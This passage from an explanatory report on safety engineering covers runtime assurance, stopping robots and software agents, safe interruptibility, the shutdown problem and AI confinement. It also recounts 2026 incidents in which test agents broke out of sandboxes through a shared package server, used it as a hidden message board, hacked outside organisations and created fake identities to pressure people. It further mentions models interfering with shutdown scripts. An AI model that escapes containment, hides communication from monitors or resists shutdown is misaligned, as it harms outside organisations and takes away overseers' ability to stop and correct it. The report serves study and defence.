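A delay of 0.1 s lowers the limit to about 1.8 m/s. The decision module can let the high-performance controller drive without restriction below that speed, and must apply the brakes when the robot reaches it.

The guarantee can fail if the figures behind it are wrong. If the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 1 m/s², a switch at 1.8 m/s comes too late, and the robot hits the wall at about 1.3 m/s. An engineer can allow for this by always assuming the wet-floor figure, but the robot must then slow to about 1.3 m/s at that distance even when the floor is dry.

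Few machines have a safety limit that can be written in one line. For an aircraft or an arm with seven joints, working out every recoverable state in advance may be intractable. The decision module can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the machine's current state and check that it ends somewhere safe. Hobbs and colleagues note that this copes better with changing surroundings, but the prediction may become less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer. Checks based on formulas worked out in advance need very little computation, but according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), they can make the switch too cautious, so that the backup takes over when it isn't needed.

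Sometimes the backup is too complicated to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes how to check the backup's plans during operation. Before the machine carries out a new command, the backup must produce a sequence of commands that would bring the machine to safety afterwards. If that sequence fails the check, the machine falls back on the last one that passed. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding, even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

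The main attraction of runtime assurance for a machine that learns is that the safety argument doesn't depend on how the high-performance controller works. A company can retrain that controller every week without verifying the backup again. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says the aim is to limit a learned controller's authority, because such controllers still can't be completely verified. Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the high-performance controller.

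Simplex can also defend against attackers. *S3A* (2012) considers a complex controller infected with malware. In the version of Simplex it builds on, the backup and the decision module run on a separate chip, so malware on the main processor can send any command but can't rewrite the decision module.

### Adjusting a command

A Simplex switch hands over all control at once, which can make a machine's movements jerky. If the decision module returns control as soon as the danger has passed, the high-performance controller may steer the machine straight back towards the wall, and the two controllers will keep alternating. Designers can require the backup to keep control until the machine meets a stricter condition, or they can use a safety filter, which changes each command only as much as safety requires.

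Many filters rely on a barrier condition. Let $h$ be a safety margin that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the limit. The condition is

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but it must shrink more and more slowly as it approaches zero. A margin that obeys the condition stays at or above $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, so it never reaches zero. At each moment, the filter picks the permitted command that is closest to the one the controller wanted.

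For the delivery robot, the simplest margin is the distance to the wall. It shrinks at the robot's speed, so the condition becomes $v \le \alpha h$. With $\alpha$ set to 2 per second, the robot may move at 2 m/s when it is 1 m away, 1 m/s at half a metre and 0.2 m/s at 10 cm. But following this limit from 1 m would take an initial deceleration of 4 m/s², twice what the brakes can provide. For the brakes to be sufficient, $\alpha$ can be at most about 1.4, which lowers the speed limit at 1 m to 1.4 m/s, nearly a third less than the brakes would allow. An engineer could recover the lost speed by including the robot's speed in the definition of $h$, but finding such a function is usually hard for more complicated machines.

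In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) put a filter of this kind on a robot arm. The arm's learned controller, $\pi_{0.5}$, turns camera images and written instructions into movements, but does not explicitly represent free space. The filter uses depth sensors to map obstacles and computes a margin that is zero on the obstacles' surfaces and positive in free space. It then applies the barrier condition to points spread over the whole arm. When the gripper picks something up, the filter adds points around the object, since a long box can hit a shelf that the arm itself would clear.

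On SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark, the filter raised the collision avoidance rate from 23.1 per cent to 91.2 per cent without retraining the controller. The arm also completed more of its tasks. But a failure rate of nearly 9 per cent would be unacceptable beside a worker. The collisions needn't contradict the mathematical guarantee, which assumes that the sensors never underestimate an obstacle's size and that the arm follows its corrected commands closely. Wilkinson and colleagues also ran the filter on a real arm, with moving obstacles and people getting in its way.

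The filter works because somebody can express a collision as a distance. It wouldn't have stopped the robot in *LEASH* from carrying a cup of milk over a power strip, since the cup didn't touch anything. Filters that learn a margin from images can enforce rules that nobody knows how to write as a formula, but they offer a weaker guarantee. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) found that such filters reduced collisions, but collision rates stayed high on a grabbing task and a wiping task when the filters had only camera images and a written rule.

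### When stopping is safe

The simplest backup is to stop. This suits the delivery robot because it stays still once stopped, with no further action from the backup. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight, so its backup might circle at a safe height. A spacecraft could move to an orbit that stays clear of other craft.

Even a factory robot can stop in several ways. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories:

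- A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors immediately.
- A category 1 stop uses the motors to bring the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power.
- A category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled halt, but leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so it always ends with the power off. For the castings arm, a category 0 stop depends on the fewest components, but the arm may drift off its path as the brakes engage. A category 1 stop can keep it on its path. A category 2 stop leaves the power on, so the arm can resume quickly. This suits a worker who clears jams several times a shift, but something then has to check that the arm stays still.

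All three assume that a machine is safe without power, or at least that it can hold still. A walking robot can do neither, because it needs its motors to stay upright. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, by Nathan Bivans of FORT Robotics, warns that a category 0 stop could make a humanoid fall, and that the fall might be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. FORT sells safety systems for robots, so Bivans has a commercial interest in the problem, but the physics supports him. A 68 kg robot, about the 150 pounds he mentions, releases over 500 joules if its centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, compared with about 0.6 joules for a 10 kg arm moving at 0.34 m/s, the contact speed limit calculated earlier.

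A humanoid could stop more safely by widening its stance, crouching or sitting down before cutting the power. But this requires working motors, balance sensors and balance software, and a fault in any of these may be the reason for stopping. A backup that can do this is not much simpler than the controller it replaces. If the robot learned to balance through training, the backup may also contain a neural network that nobody can verify. Engineers could keep a separate, simpler program just for sitting down, and use a category 0 stop only if that fails.

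ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots with legs or wheels that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In mid-2026 it was still a committee draft, on which the committee's members were commenting, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. The draft applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and leaves the integration of robots into particular applications to a second part. A study group at the engineering association IEEE published recommendations on balance and falling in September 2025. Oitzman (2025), in *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*, reports that the group's leader expected finished standards to take another 18 to 36 months, which would put them between March 2027 and September 2028.

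### Stopping a software agent halfway through

Halting a software agent may do harm, even though the agent can't fall over. Suppose the payment agent moves £5,000 between two company accounts by withdrawing it from one and then depositing it in the other. If somebody stops the agent between the two steps, the money has left the first account but not reached the second. Restarting the agent may make things worse, because if it repeats the transfer from the beginning, it withdraws another £5,000.

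Some rules that make agents safer also make them harder to stop safely. A restore constraint, for example, allows an agent to uncompress a file if it compresses the file again later. If somebody halts the agent before then, the file stays uncompressed.

Database engineers have dealt with the simplest cases for decades. They group steps into a transaction, which either completes as a whole or has no effect, so a crash can't take money out of one account without adding it to the other. They also give each payment request a number, so that the bank can recognise a repeated request and ignore it. Both methods work only inside systems that support them, so a single transaction can't cover a bank transfer, an email to a supplier and an edit to a public web page.

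For longer tasks, designers can try to make each action reversible. The coding agent could replace a database table in this order:

1. Copy the old table.
2. Build the new table beside it and compare the two.
3. Direct the company's programs to the new table.
4. Delete the old table a week later, after a person has approved it.

An engineer who stops the agent during the first three steps can return to the old table, but would need to copy back any records that customers have added to the new one. The irreversible step comes last, which leaves time to notice mistakes. An outgoing email is harder to reverse, but a mail server could hold it for ten minutes so that somebody can cancel it.

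This suggests how Simplex might work for software. The decision module would allow an action only if a tested undo procedure could still return the system to an acceptable state, and would send all other actions to a person. The hard part is knowing what an undo procedure misses. A refund returns a customer's money but not the overdraft fee she paid in the meantime, and nobody can make a stranger forget a leaked document. OpenAI recommends that developers release a model gradually, monitor it, and keep the ability to "intervene, pause, or roll back when problems emerge". Pausing is usually by far the easiest of the three to guarantee.

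### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In the summer of 2026, after its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI changed how it supervises models in training and testing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the new procedure. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to other programs that examine the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of first detecting the activity. If the monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams are called in. They then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

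The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Without it, an alert that nobody understood might lead to hours of discussion while the model kept working. With it, the teams will pause some harmless runs. If only one unresolved alert in 50 is real, pausing is worthwhile when a real violation would do more than 50 times as much harm as a pause. That seems likely for a model that might attack other companies. A training run is also unusually easy to pause, because its developers routinely save copies of the model during training. The rule would be harder to justify for an agent in the middle of moving a hospital's patient records.

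The process could still be too slow. The two half-hours allow up to an hour between the first suspicion and the decision to pause, and a fast agent can do a lot in that time. The rule also depends on people carrying it out, which they failed to do promptly in September. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that a research model reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. Monitoring detected this, and a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

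OpenAI announced a new stopping system, Control Room, on 9 November 2026. Every research job has an identification number, and the software that runs the models checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI put the check in that software, rather than in each research program, because researchers write many such programs and change them often. When a person or monitoring program tells Control Room to stop a job, the job stops receiving model output within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, every job loses access to the models.

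This stop is better than asking the agent or its surrounding program to shut itself down. It removes the model's output much as a category 0 stop removes a motor's power, and it has a similar weakness. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that a stopped job's other software may keep running. A script that the model wrote and started a minute earlier could therefore keep copying files. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results. Control Room speeds up only the last stage. If the teams take the full hour to raise and examine an alert, a 35-second stop makes up about 1 per cent of the total time.

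### Why a learning agent may avoid interruption

So far, the agent has had no reason to care whether anyone stops it, but training can give it one. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong imagine a robot that can either sort boxes in a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more valuable, but when it rains, someone has to switch the robot off and carry it in. The robot learns from the rewards it receives, and these interruptions reduce its reward for going outside, so it may undervalue going outside and stay indoors.

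Suppose the robot gets a reward of 10 for fetching a box from outside, 7 for sorting, and 2 for going back empty-handed. If people force it to go back half the time, going outside yields only 6 on average, so the robot learns to sort instead. A robot that happened to go where nobody could see it would collect the full 10, and training would strengthen that habit even if the robot didn't understand what an interruption is or want to avoid one.

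Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how much reward will follow if the robot takes action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step, the robot moves its estimate towards a target. In Q-learning, the target is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward it has just received, $s'$ is its new situation, and $\gamma$ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. In Sarsa, the target is $r + \gamma Q(s', a')$, where $a'$ is the action that the robot actually takes next. If people force it to turn back, Sarsa counts turning back as the robot's own action. Ignoring the discount, Sarsa arrives at 6 for going outside, while Q-learning arrives at 10 because it always assumes the best available action.

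Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, meaning the agent eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody interrupted it. Sarsa is not, but it becomes safely interruptible if its update target uses the action the agent would have chosen without interruption. They also showed that designers could make certain idealised agents, which no real computer could run, safely interruptible in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate.

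The proof for Q-learning requires a world with a finite number of situations, each of which the agent can reach from any other. The agent must keep exploring all of them forever. An interruption must override the agent's actions without changing its rewards or the way the world works. The probability of interruption must stay below 1, though it may approach 1 over time if it does so slowly enough for the agent to keep learning what would have happened without the interruption. The result holds only in the limit of endless learning, so it guarantees little about an agent after a fixed amount of training.

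Today's language-model agents are some way from meeting these conditions. Developers often train them with methods that, like Sarsa, learn from what the agent actually did. If a monitor halts a run and the run scores zero because the task is unfinished, training discourages whatever led to the halt. The agent may learn to avoid the harmful action, or only to avoid performing it where the monitor could detect it. Developers could leave halted runs out of the training data, but the data would still include runs in which the agent did something harmful and the monitor missed it.

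### The shutdown problem

An agent that plans can have a reason to avoid being switched off even if nobody has ever interrupted it, because it can work out that being switched off would keep it from finishing its task. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues asked what goal would make such an agent accept being switched off. They wanted an agent that shuts down when people press a button and doesn't try to prevent them from pressing it or make them press it. Any programs or successors it creates should behave the same way. Until somebody presses the button, the agent should do its ordinary job well.

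The obvious approach is to reward the agent for its task if nobody presses the button and for shutting down if somebody does, but this can give the agent a reason to interfere with the button. Suppose it gets 100 points for finishing the task and 10 for shutting down, and there is an even chance that somebody will press the button. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects 55 points. If it can disable the button by giving up 5 points, it expects 95, so it does. Raising the reward for shutting down to 120 points creates another problem, because the agent now gains by alarming people until they press the button.

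Soares and colleagues examined a method that Armstrong had suggested, which gives the agent just enough extra points to make it indifferent to whether somebody presses the button. In this example, it would get 90 extra points if somebody pressed the button, for a total of 100 either way. The agent would lose 5 points and gain nothing by disabling the button, so it leaves the button alone.

Indifference has drawbacks, though. If a wire to the button comes loose and repairing it would lower the agent's score by 1 point, the agent won't repair it. If it writes a helper program, it has no reason to make that program obey the button. Since the compensation cancels whatever the agent would lose by shutting down, the agent plans as though nobody will press the button, and doesn't leave its work in a state from which people could recover. An indifferent payment agent would let itself be stopped after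 £5,000 had left one account but before it reached the other. Soares and colleagues found that none of the proposals they studied met all their requirements, and left the problem open.

In 2025 tests by Palisade Research, some OpenAI models interfered with a script meant to shut them down, occasionally even after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown, according to The Hans India's *AI Shutdown Failure*. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

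Companies can avoid part of the shutdown problem by building a stop that doesn't need the agent's cooperation. Control Room works whether or not a model cooperates, provided the model can't alter Control Room or run its computing elsewhere. The research model that reached an outside chatbot in September had already found a possible source of help that OpenAI's own stop could not switch off.

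## Keeping a machine and its attackers apart from the outside world

A factory that cannot make a robot arm harmless can put a fence round it. If the integrator of the castings arm had chosen a fence, workers would enter through an interlocked gate, which has a switch that stops the arm when somebody opens the gate. A worker can walk 0.8 m in the time the arm takes to stop, so a gate less than 0.8 m from the arm's reach also needs a lock that keeps it shut until the arm has stopped.

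The fence keeps the workers out and the arm in. But the castings have to pass through it on a conveyor, so the integrator has to make sure nobody can reach the arm through the conveyor's opening.

Containment means restricting the systems, networks and people that a machine can affect, and it has the same difficulty with software. A coding agent is useless if it can't read files or hand back its code, so its containment needs openings too. Unlike the arm, which will never look for a way through the conveyor opening, an agent might look for a way out through its openings.

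### The confinement problem

The computer scientist Butler Lampson described the software version of the problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). Suppose a customer runs a tax program that a stranger wrote. The program needs the customer's income to calculate the tax, but the customer wants to be sure that it doesn't send the figures to its author.

The program could write the customer's data to a file its author can read, or hide the data in a legitimate output, such as the bill for its services. It could also use a covert channel, for example by working the processor hard to signal a 1 and sitting idle to signal a 0, while a second program measures how slowly the computer is running. Lampson concluded that if a confined program calls another program, the customer must either trust that program or confine it as well.

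Yampolskiy later adapted the problem to AI. Yampolskiy and Fox define the task as keeping an AI in an environment from which it can't exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless whoever is in charge authorises it. They consider an AI to have escaped if it exchanges information without that authorisation. Lampson worried about a dishonest author who had built a leak into the program, whereas in Yampolskiy's version the program may find the leak itself.

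### Safe questions

One way to narrow the opening is to restrict what the machine may say. Yampolskiy proposed asking it only safe questions, which have a fixed list of possible answers that a person could check without the machine's help. Yampolskiy and Fox give the example of a scientist with two candidate cures for cancer that he thinks are equally likely to work. Each would take about three years to develop and test, so he asks the AI which to try first.

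Suppose exactly one of the two cures works. If the scientist tosses a coin, he has a cure after three or six years, 4.5 on average. He has it after three years if the advice is perfect and after six if it is always wrong. People devised both cures, so neither can be a trick by the AI to escape.

Yampolskiy and Fox say that the AI's help can speed up progress but "in no way change the outcome". This slightly understates the risk, because a dishonest AI would delay the cure by an average of a year and a half compared with the coin, and patients would die in the meantime. But the scientist knows the worst case before he asks, which he wouldn't if the AI had designed the cure.

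The answer needs one bit per option, a 1 for the cure to try first and a 0 for the other. With $n$ options and $q$ questions, the machine can send at most $nq$ bits. Two bits leave almost no room for a hidden message, whereas a page of 2,000 eight-bit characters holds 16,000 bits. The answers to a thousand questions about pairs of cures would carry 2,000 bits, enough for 250 characters, so somebody also has to limit the number of questions.

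The timing of the answer can be a covert channel. If the machine can choose which second of a minute to reply in, that choice carries $\log_2 60$, or nearly six bits, about three times as much as the answer itself. A simple program could close this channel by holding every reply until the minute is up.

Safe questions severely restrict what a machine can be used for. Nobody can turn a request for a new computer program into a list of prepared options, and a person who could write out the options would hardly need a coding agent. The protocol suits a machine so dangerous that its owners would settle for only a few bits of advice from it, whereas companies use today's agents for open-ended work such as writing programs.

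Yampolskiy and Fox call confinement a stopgap even with this protocol. Experts would review each question, but a machine more intelligent than the experts could outwit them or persuade a guard to release it. They also say complete physical isolation is impossible, because even the tiny currents in the machine's circuits interact with the outside world. They still thought confinement might be useful until superhuman machines arrived. The models that escaped in 2026 got out through a shared server and internet connections that somebody had left open, without needing to persuade a guard or manipulate electric currents.

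### Why three barriers may be little better than one

Since any barrier can fail, engineers usually put several in a row. Suppose a laboratory has three barriers between an agent and the internet, and each fails once in 100 demands, a demand being an occasion when something tests the barrier. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

$$0.01^3 = 0.000001,$$

or once in a million demands.

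Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures have a common cause that defeats all three. Reliability engineers call this fraction $\beta$. If $p$ is the failure probability of each barrier, the probability that all three fail is about

$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^3 = 0.001 + 0.0000007,$$

or once in a thousand demands. The common cause makes the barriers a thousand times less effective together, and it accounts for nearly all of the remaining risk. A fourth barrier with the same weakness would change almost nothing. Reducing $\beta$ from a tenth to a hundredth would make a joint failure about ten times rarer.

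The difference matters to a company that runs many tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, initially searched 141,006 test runs for escapes. If every run had tested three such barriers once, the expected number of runs in which all three failed together would be 0.14 with independent barriers and about 141 with the common cause. Most real runs probably never test all the barriers, but a persistent agent may test them many times in a single run and can learn from each failed attempt.

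### The server behind OpenAI's barriers

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The agents weren't supposed to reach the internet or communicate with each other. But they sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let the sandboxes connect to Artifactory, an internal package server that could fetch packages from the internet.

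OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents used the server as a message board, exploited flaws in it to get onto the internet, and gained administrator powers over it. The barriers between agents, the barrier between the agents and the internet, and the server's own access controls had all depended on the same program, and many of the sandboxes shared one credential for it. Lampson's rule covers this case because the confined agents were calling a program that OpenAI had not confined and, as it turned out, could not trust.

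OpenAI had a chance to remove the common cause before the attack. The agents' activity crashed the server on 4 July, and the security team found that somebody had taken control of it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the team withdrew the shared credential from new work, blocked the known weak points and rebuilt the server. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. A day later, agents reached the internet again through a different weakness in the same server. The repairs had fixed particular faults, but the sandboxes still depended on one program to keep them apart from everything else. OpenAI removed Artifactory from this research environment only after the attack.

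Other barriers were missing because OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability. It had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous requests, and the tests didn't use the instructions and automatic reviewer that accompany its products. The monitors that read models' reasoning weren't running either. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce the rate at which models attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that they would have helped, but a laboratory will sometimes have to remove such restraints to learn what a model can do. The sandbox then has to be strong enough to contain the model without them.

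### A mistaken belief that disabled several safeguards

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models had each broken into a real organisation's systems during tests. Irregular, an outside testing company, had supplied the environments. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so the models didn't have to break out of the test environments.

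One model took credentials from a company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. The third broke into a company's application and stopped once it concluded the company was real.

Anthropic admitted a month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had other safeguards, but its belief that the environment was sealed weakened several of them. Because of this belief, Anthropic thought it safe to run the models without their usual classifiers, and probably thought it enough to check a sample of the records afterwards. The belief also weakened the models' own restraint, since a model told it can't reach the internet has some reason to treat a real company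 as part of the exercise.

The false instruction doesn't fully explain the breaches, because in all four runs that affected one company, the model eventually recognised that the system was real and carried on. Anthropic attributes the breaches partly to recklessness and motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets new evidence so that it can keep believing it is in a simulation. An engineer would be unwise to treat the model's judgement as a barrier with a known failure rate.

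In a similar breach, a model Meta was developing hacked an outside system after an independent testing company misconfigured the model's internet access, according to an August article on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu (2026), a US congressman. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* identifies the company as Irregular and also links it to an OpenAI incident. OpenAI's report traces the Hugging Face attack to infrastructure OpenAI ran, so an outside tester's misconfiguration does not explain that attack.

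When several laboratories hire the same tester, one mistake can open all of their cells, as with the fleet of robot arms that shared a software flaw. Each laboratory may have judged the risk acceptable for its own tests without considering that the failures could happen at the same time.

In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a security test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there. According to the article on the congressman's website, the model created fake online identities to press people into approving malicious changes to a software project. A test that needs the live internet gives up containment, so it has to rely on limits, monitoring and a way to stop the model quickly.

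### How long the breaches went unnoticed

OpenAI's agents regained internet access on 8 July and first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and it connected its agents to the attack a day later. By then Hugging Face had discovered and announced the intrusion. In terms of the inequality used earlier for the coding agent, $T_{\text{harm}}$ was about three days and $T_{\text{detect}}$ alone was 11 days.

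OpenAI had warnings much earlier. It reports that one of its teams noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access around 26 May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents using the package server to send messages and reach other systems. They advised that the test could continue. The leaders who handled the server's crash in July didn't know how significant the message board was. OpenAI had detected the problem, but the information hadn't reached anyone who both understood it and was responsible for acting on it. Carlucci and colleagues had looked for unassigned responsibilities of this kind in their hazard analysis of a typical developer.

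OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That would have been early enough to prevent it if somebody had stopped the agents. But OpenAI improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the result probably overstates how well the monitors would detect a different kind of escape.

Anthropic took much longer to find its three incidents. The earliest happened in April, and the company found all three on 24 July, the day after it began looking. The two affected organisations it could reach at first had not noticed anything. Greg Casar, a US congressman who had demanded the test records, objected that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the breaches. Casar (2026) also asked whether anyone had collected the test environments' network logs, and who was responsible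 for reading them.

The logs of a cell with no internet access are unusually easy to monitor. The cell should make no outside connections, so a single one is enough to raise the alarm, whatever the model intended. This rule would probably have caught Anthropic's breaches at once. It wouldn't have been enough at OpenAI, where the sandboxes were allowed to contact the package server. Somebody would also have had to watch which outside addresses the server was contacting, and on whose behalf.

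Even Anthropic's first search for breaches missed one. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this fourth breach, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. The AI agents that selected records for the first search had overlooked a group of tests that also had internet access. Staff found these tests in August, about seven months after the breach, while gathering records for an outside reviewer.

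Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude examine the 9.2 million flagged records. This review found the same four breaches and no others as serious. All four came from tests the same partner built.

Less serious cases emerged later. According to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian-language report citing Bloomberg, one Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder through a web form. Other Claude agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. Anthropic said the practical consequences were minimal, and it restricted some of its models' internet access during testing. A network barrier that lets a model browse the police website would also let it submit a form there, so preventing this requires a separate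 limit on submitting forms.

### What the laboratories rebuilt

Both companies have moved towards several independent barriers. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines that isolate it more strongly from the host computer. It applies separate network restrictions at the sandbox and at the surrounding cluster of computers, and has added controls to stop a compromised program from changing its own restrictions. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that sandboxes can reach. Its standard is that one compromised program or service must not be enough to give access to the internet.

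How independent the two sets of restrictions are depends on how people maintain them. If an engineer copies the same list of approved addresses into both, a mistaken entry creates a gap in both. OpenAI recognises that such gaps appear over time, as staff make small changes that seem unrelated to security. It plans to have its own models attack the barriers continuously, which could reveal a new gap soon after it appears. This is less reassuring if the model in the sandbox is better at finding gaps than the models that test the barriers.

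OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted a large training run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place. The rebuilt containment did not prevent the September escape to an outside chatbot, but staff ended that escape within hours. In the summer, agents had been getting onto the internet for weeks.

Anthropic concentrated on its tests. It built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape or unexpected internet access, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its riskiest internal tests into stronger sandboxes. A review of its existing sandboxes had found configuration errors that models had used, though none had led to a breach outside.

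It has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow new practices:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and its only outside connection is to the model being tested. Testers check this before every evaluation.
- The model tries to escape under close supervision before the real test begins, ideally inside a second sandbox, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds.
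- Testers confirm that each task can be solved.
- The instructions say what the model may and may not do, and a monitor ends the run if the model goes outside those limits.

Under the last of these practices, testers should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody leaves the connection open by mistake, the second sentence becomes false and may lead the model to think that real systems are simulated, while the first still applies. The first wording therefore prevents a single configuration error from removing both the network barrier and the model's restraint.

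Checking that tasks can be solved reduces how often agents test the barriers. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack. According to OpenAI, these made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. An agent that can't make progress on its task, and has no acceptable way to give up, has good reason to try to get past the barriers. OpenAI is now training models to report a broken task or stop safely.

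Outsiders have reviewed only part of this incident. OpenAI commissioned a report from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research, but asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings in May and June, when a different decision could have prevented the attack.

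Anthropic arranged for METR to review its breaches as well, but METR's autumn publications on the company cover other matters. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a fairly light review of one part of a company report, based only on that report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. A longer METR investigation, published on 5 November, concerns the use of AI to speed up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that investigation as separate from the inquiry into the hacking. The evidence that Anthropic's new barriers work therefore still comes mainly from Anthropic.

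### Keeping thieves away from the model

Isolating a machine also keeps people away from it. For an AI model, the most valuable thing to protect is its weights, the numbers that training produces and which determine how the model behaves. A thief who copies them can run the model on his own computers, remove its safeguards and ignore the laboratory's limits on its use. The laboratory can't get the copy back or switch it off.

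Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed five security levels for weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They defined each level by the strongest attacker a laboratory at that level could probably stop, and gave a rough idea of the resources each attacker might have.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
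| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The scale is a form of threat modelling. It doesn't give a failure rate, as a robot's performance level does, because nobody can run a billion-dollar attack a thousand times and count the successes. Experts have to judge the security level instead, and their judgement goes out of date as attackers improve. An AI agent that can do a skilled hacker's work would let a small gang attempt what used to take a hundred people, so a laboratory could drop a level even if its defences stayed the same.

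The laboratories' recent statements mostly list security measures. Anthropic says it has reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and that its computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default. In August, OpenAI said it was adding stronger protection and encryption for the weights of its more capable models. It also moved the weights of the models behind the Hugging Face attack into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations.

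These measures are sensible, but listing them doesn't show which attackers they would stop. Anthropic's risk reports are more informative on this point. The limited protection that Carlucci and colleagues noted in two of them would be roughly level 3 on RAND's scale, except that it doesn't cover the more skilled insiders that level 3 should also stop. Foreign intelligence services have the most obvious use for a stolen model, and Anthropic doesn't claim in those reports that it can keep them out.

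Weights are slower to steal than other secrets because they are so large. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each fills a terabyte. If the laboratory limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, a thief needs a million seconds, or nearly 12 days, to copy it. A password would get through the same limit in an instant. But the limit only delays the theft, and 12 days is barely longer than the 11 days between the agents' return to the internet on 8 July and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate.

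The same barriers often guard against both thieves and escaping models. Blocking outgoing traffic works against both, as does letting only a few people change the block. This saves effort but creates another common cause of failure, because whoever controls the block can defeat both protections. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters and obtained credentials for the cloud service that stores its secrets. An agent in that position has much the same powers as a bribed administrator. Laboratories used to plan separately for dishonest staff and misbehaving models, but they now have to protect the same credentials from both.

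An attacker may not need a model's weights to use it. In April 2026, Anthropic investigated a report that an unauthorised group had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to selected partners. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the reported access was through an outside vendor's environment. People who get in this way can't remove the safeguards built into the model, and Anthropic can cut them off once it notices them. Until then, they can use a model that the company considered too dangerous for general release.

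## Showing that a safeguard works

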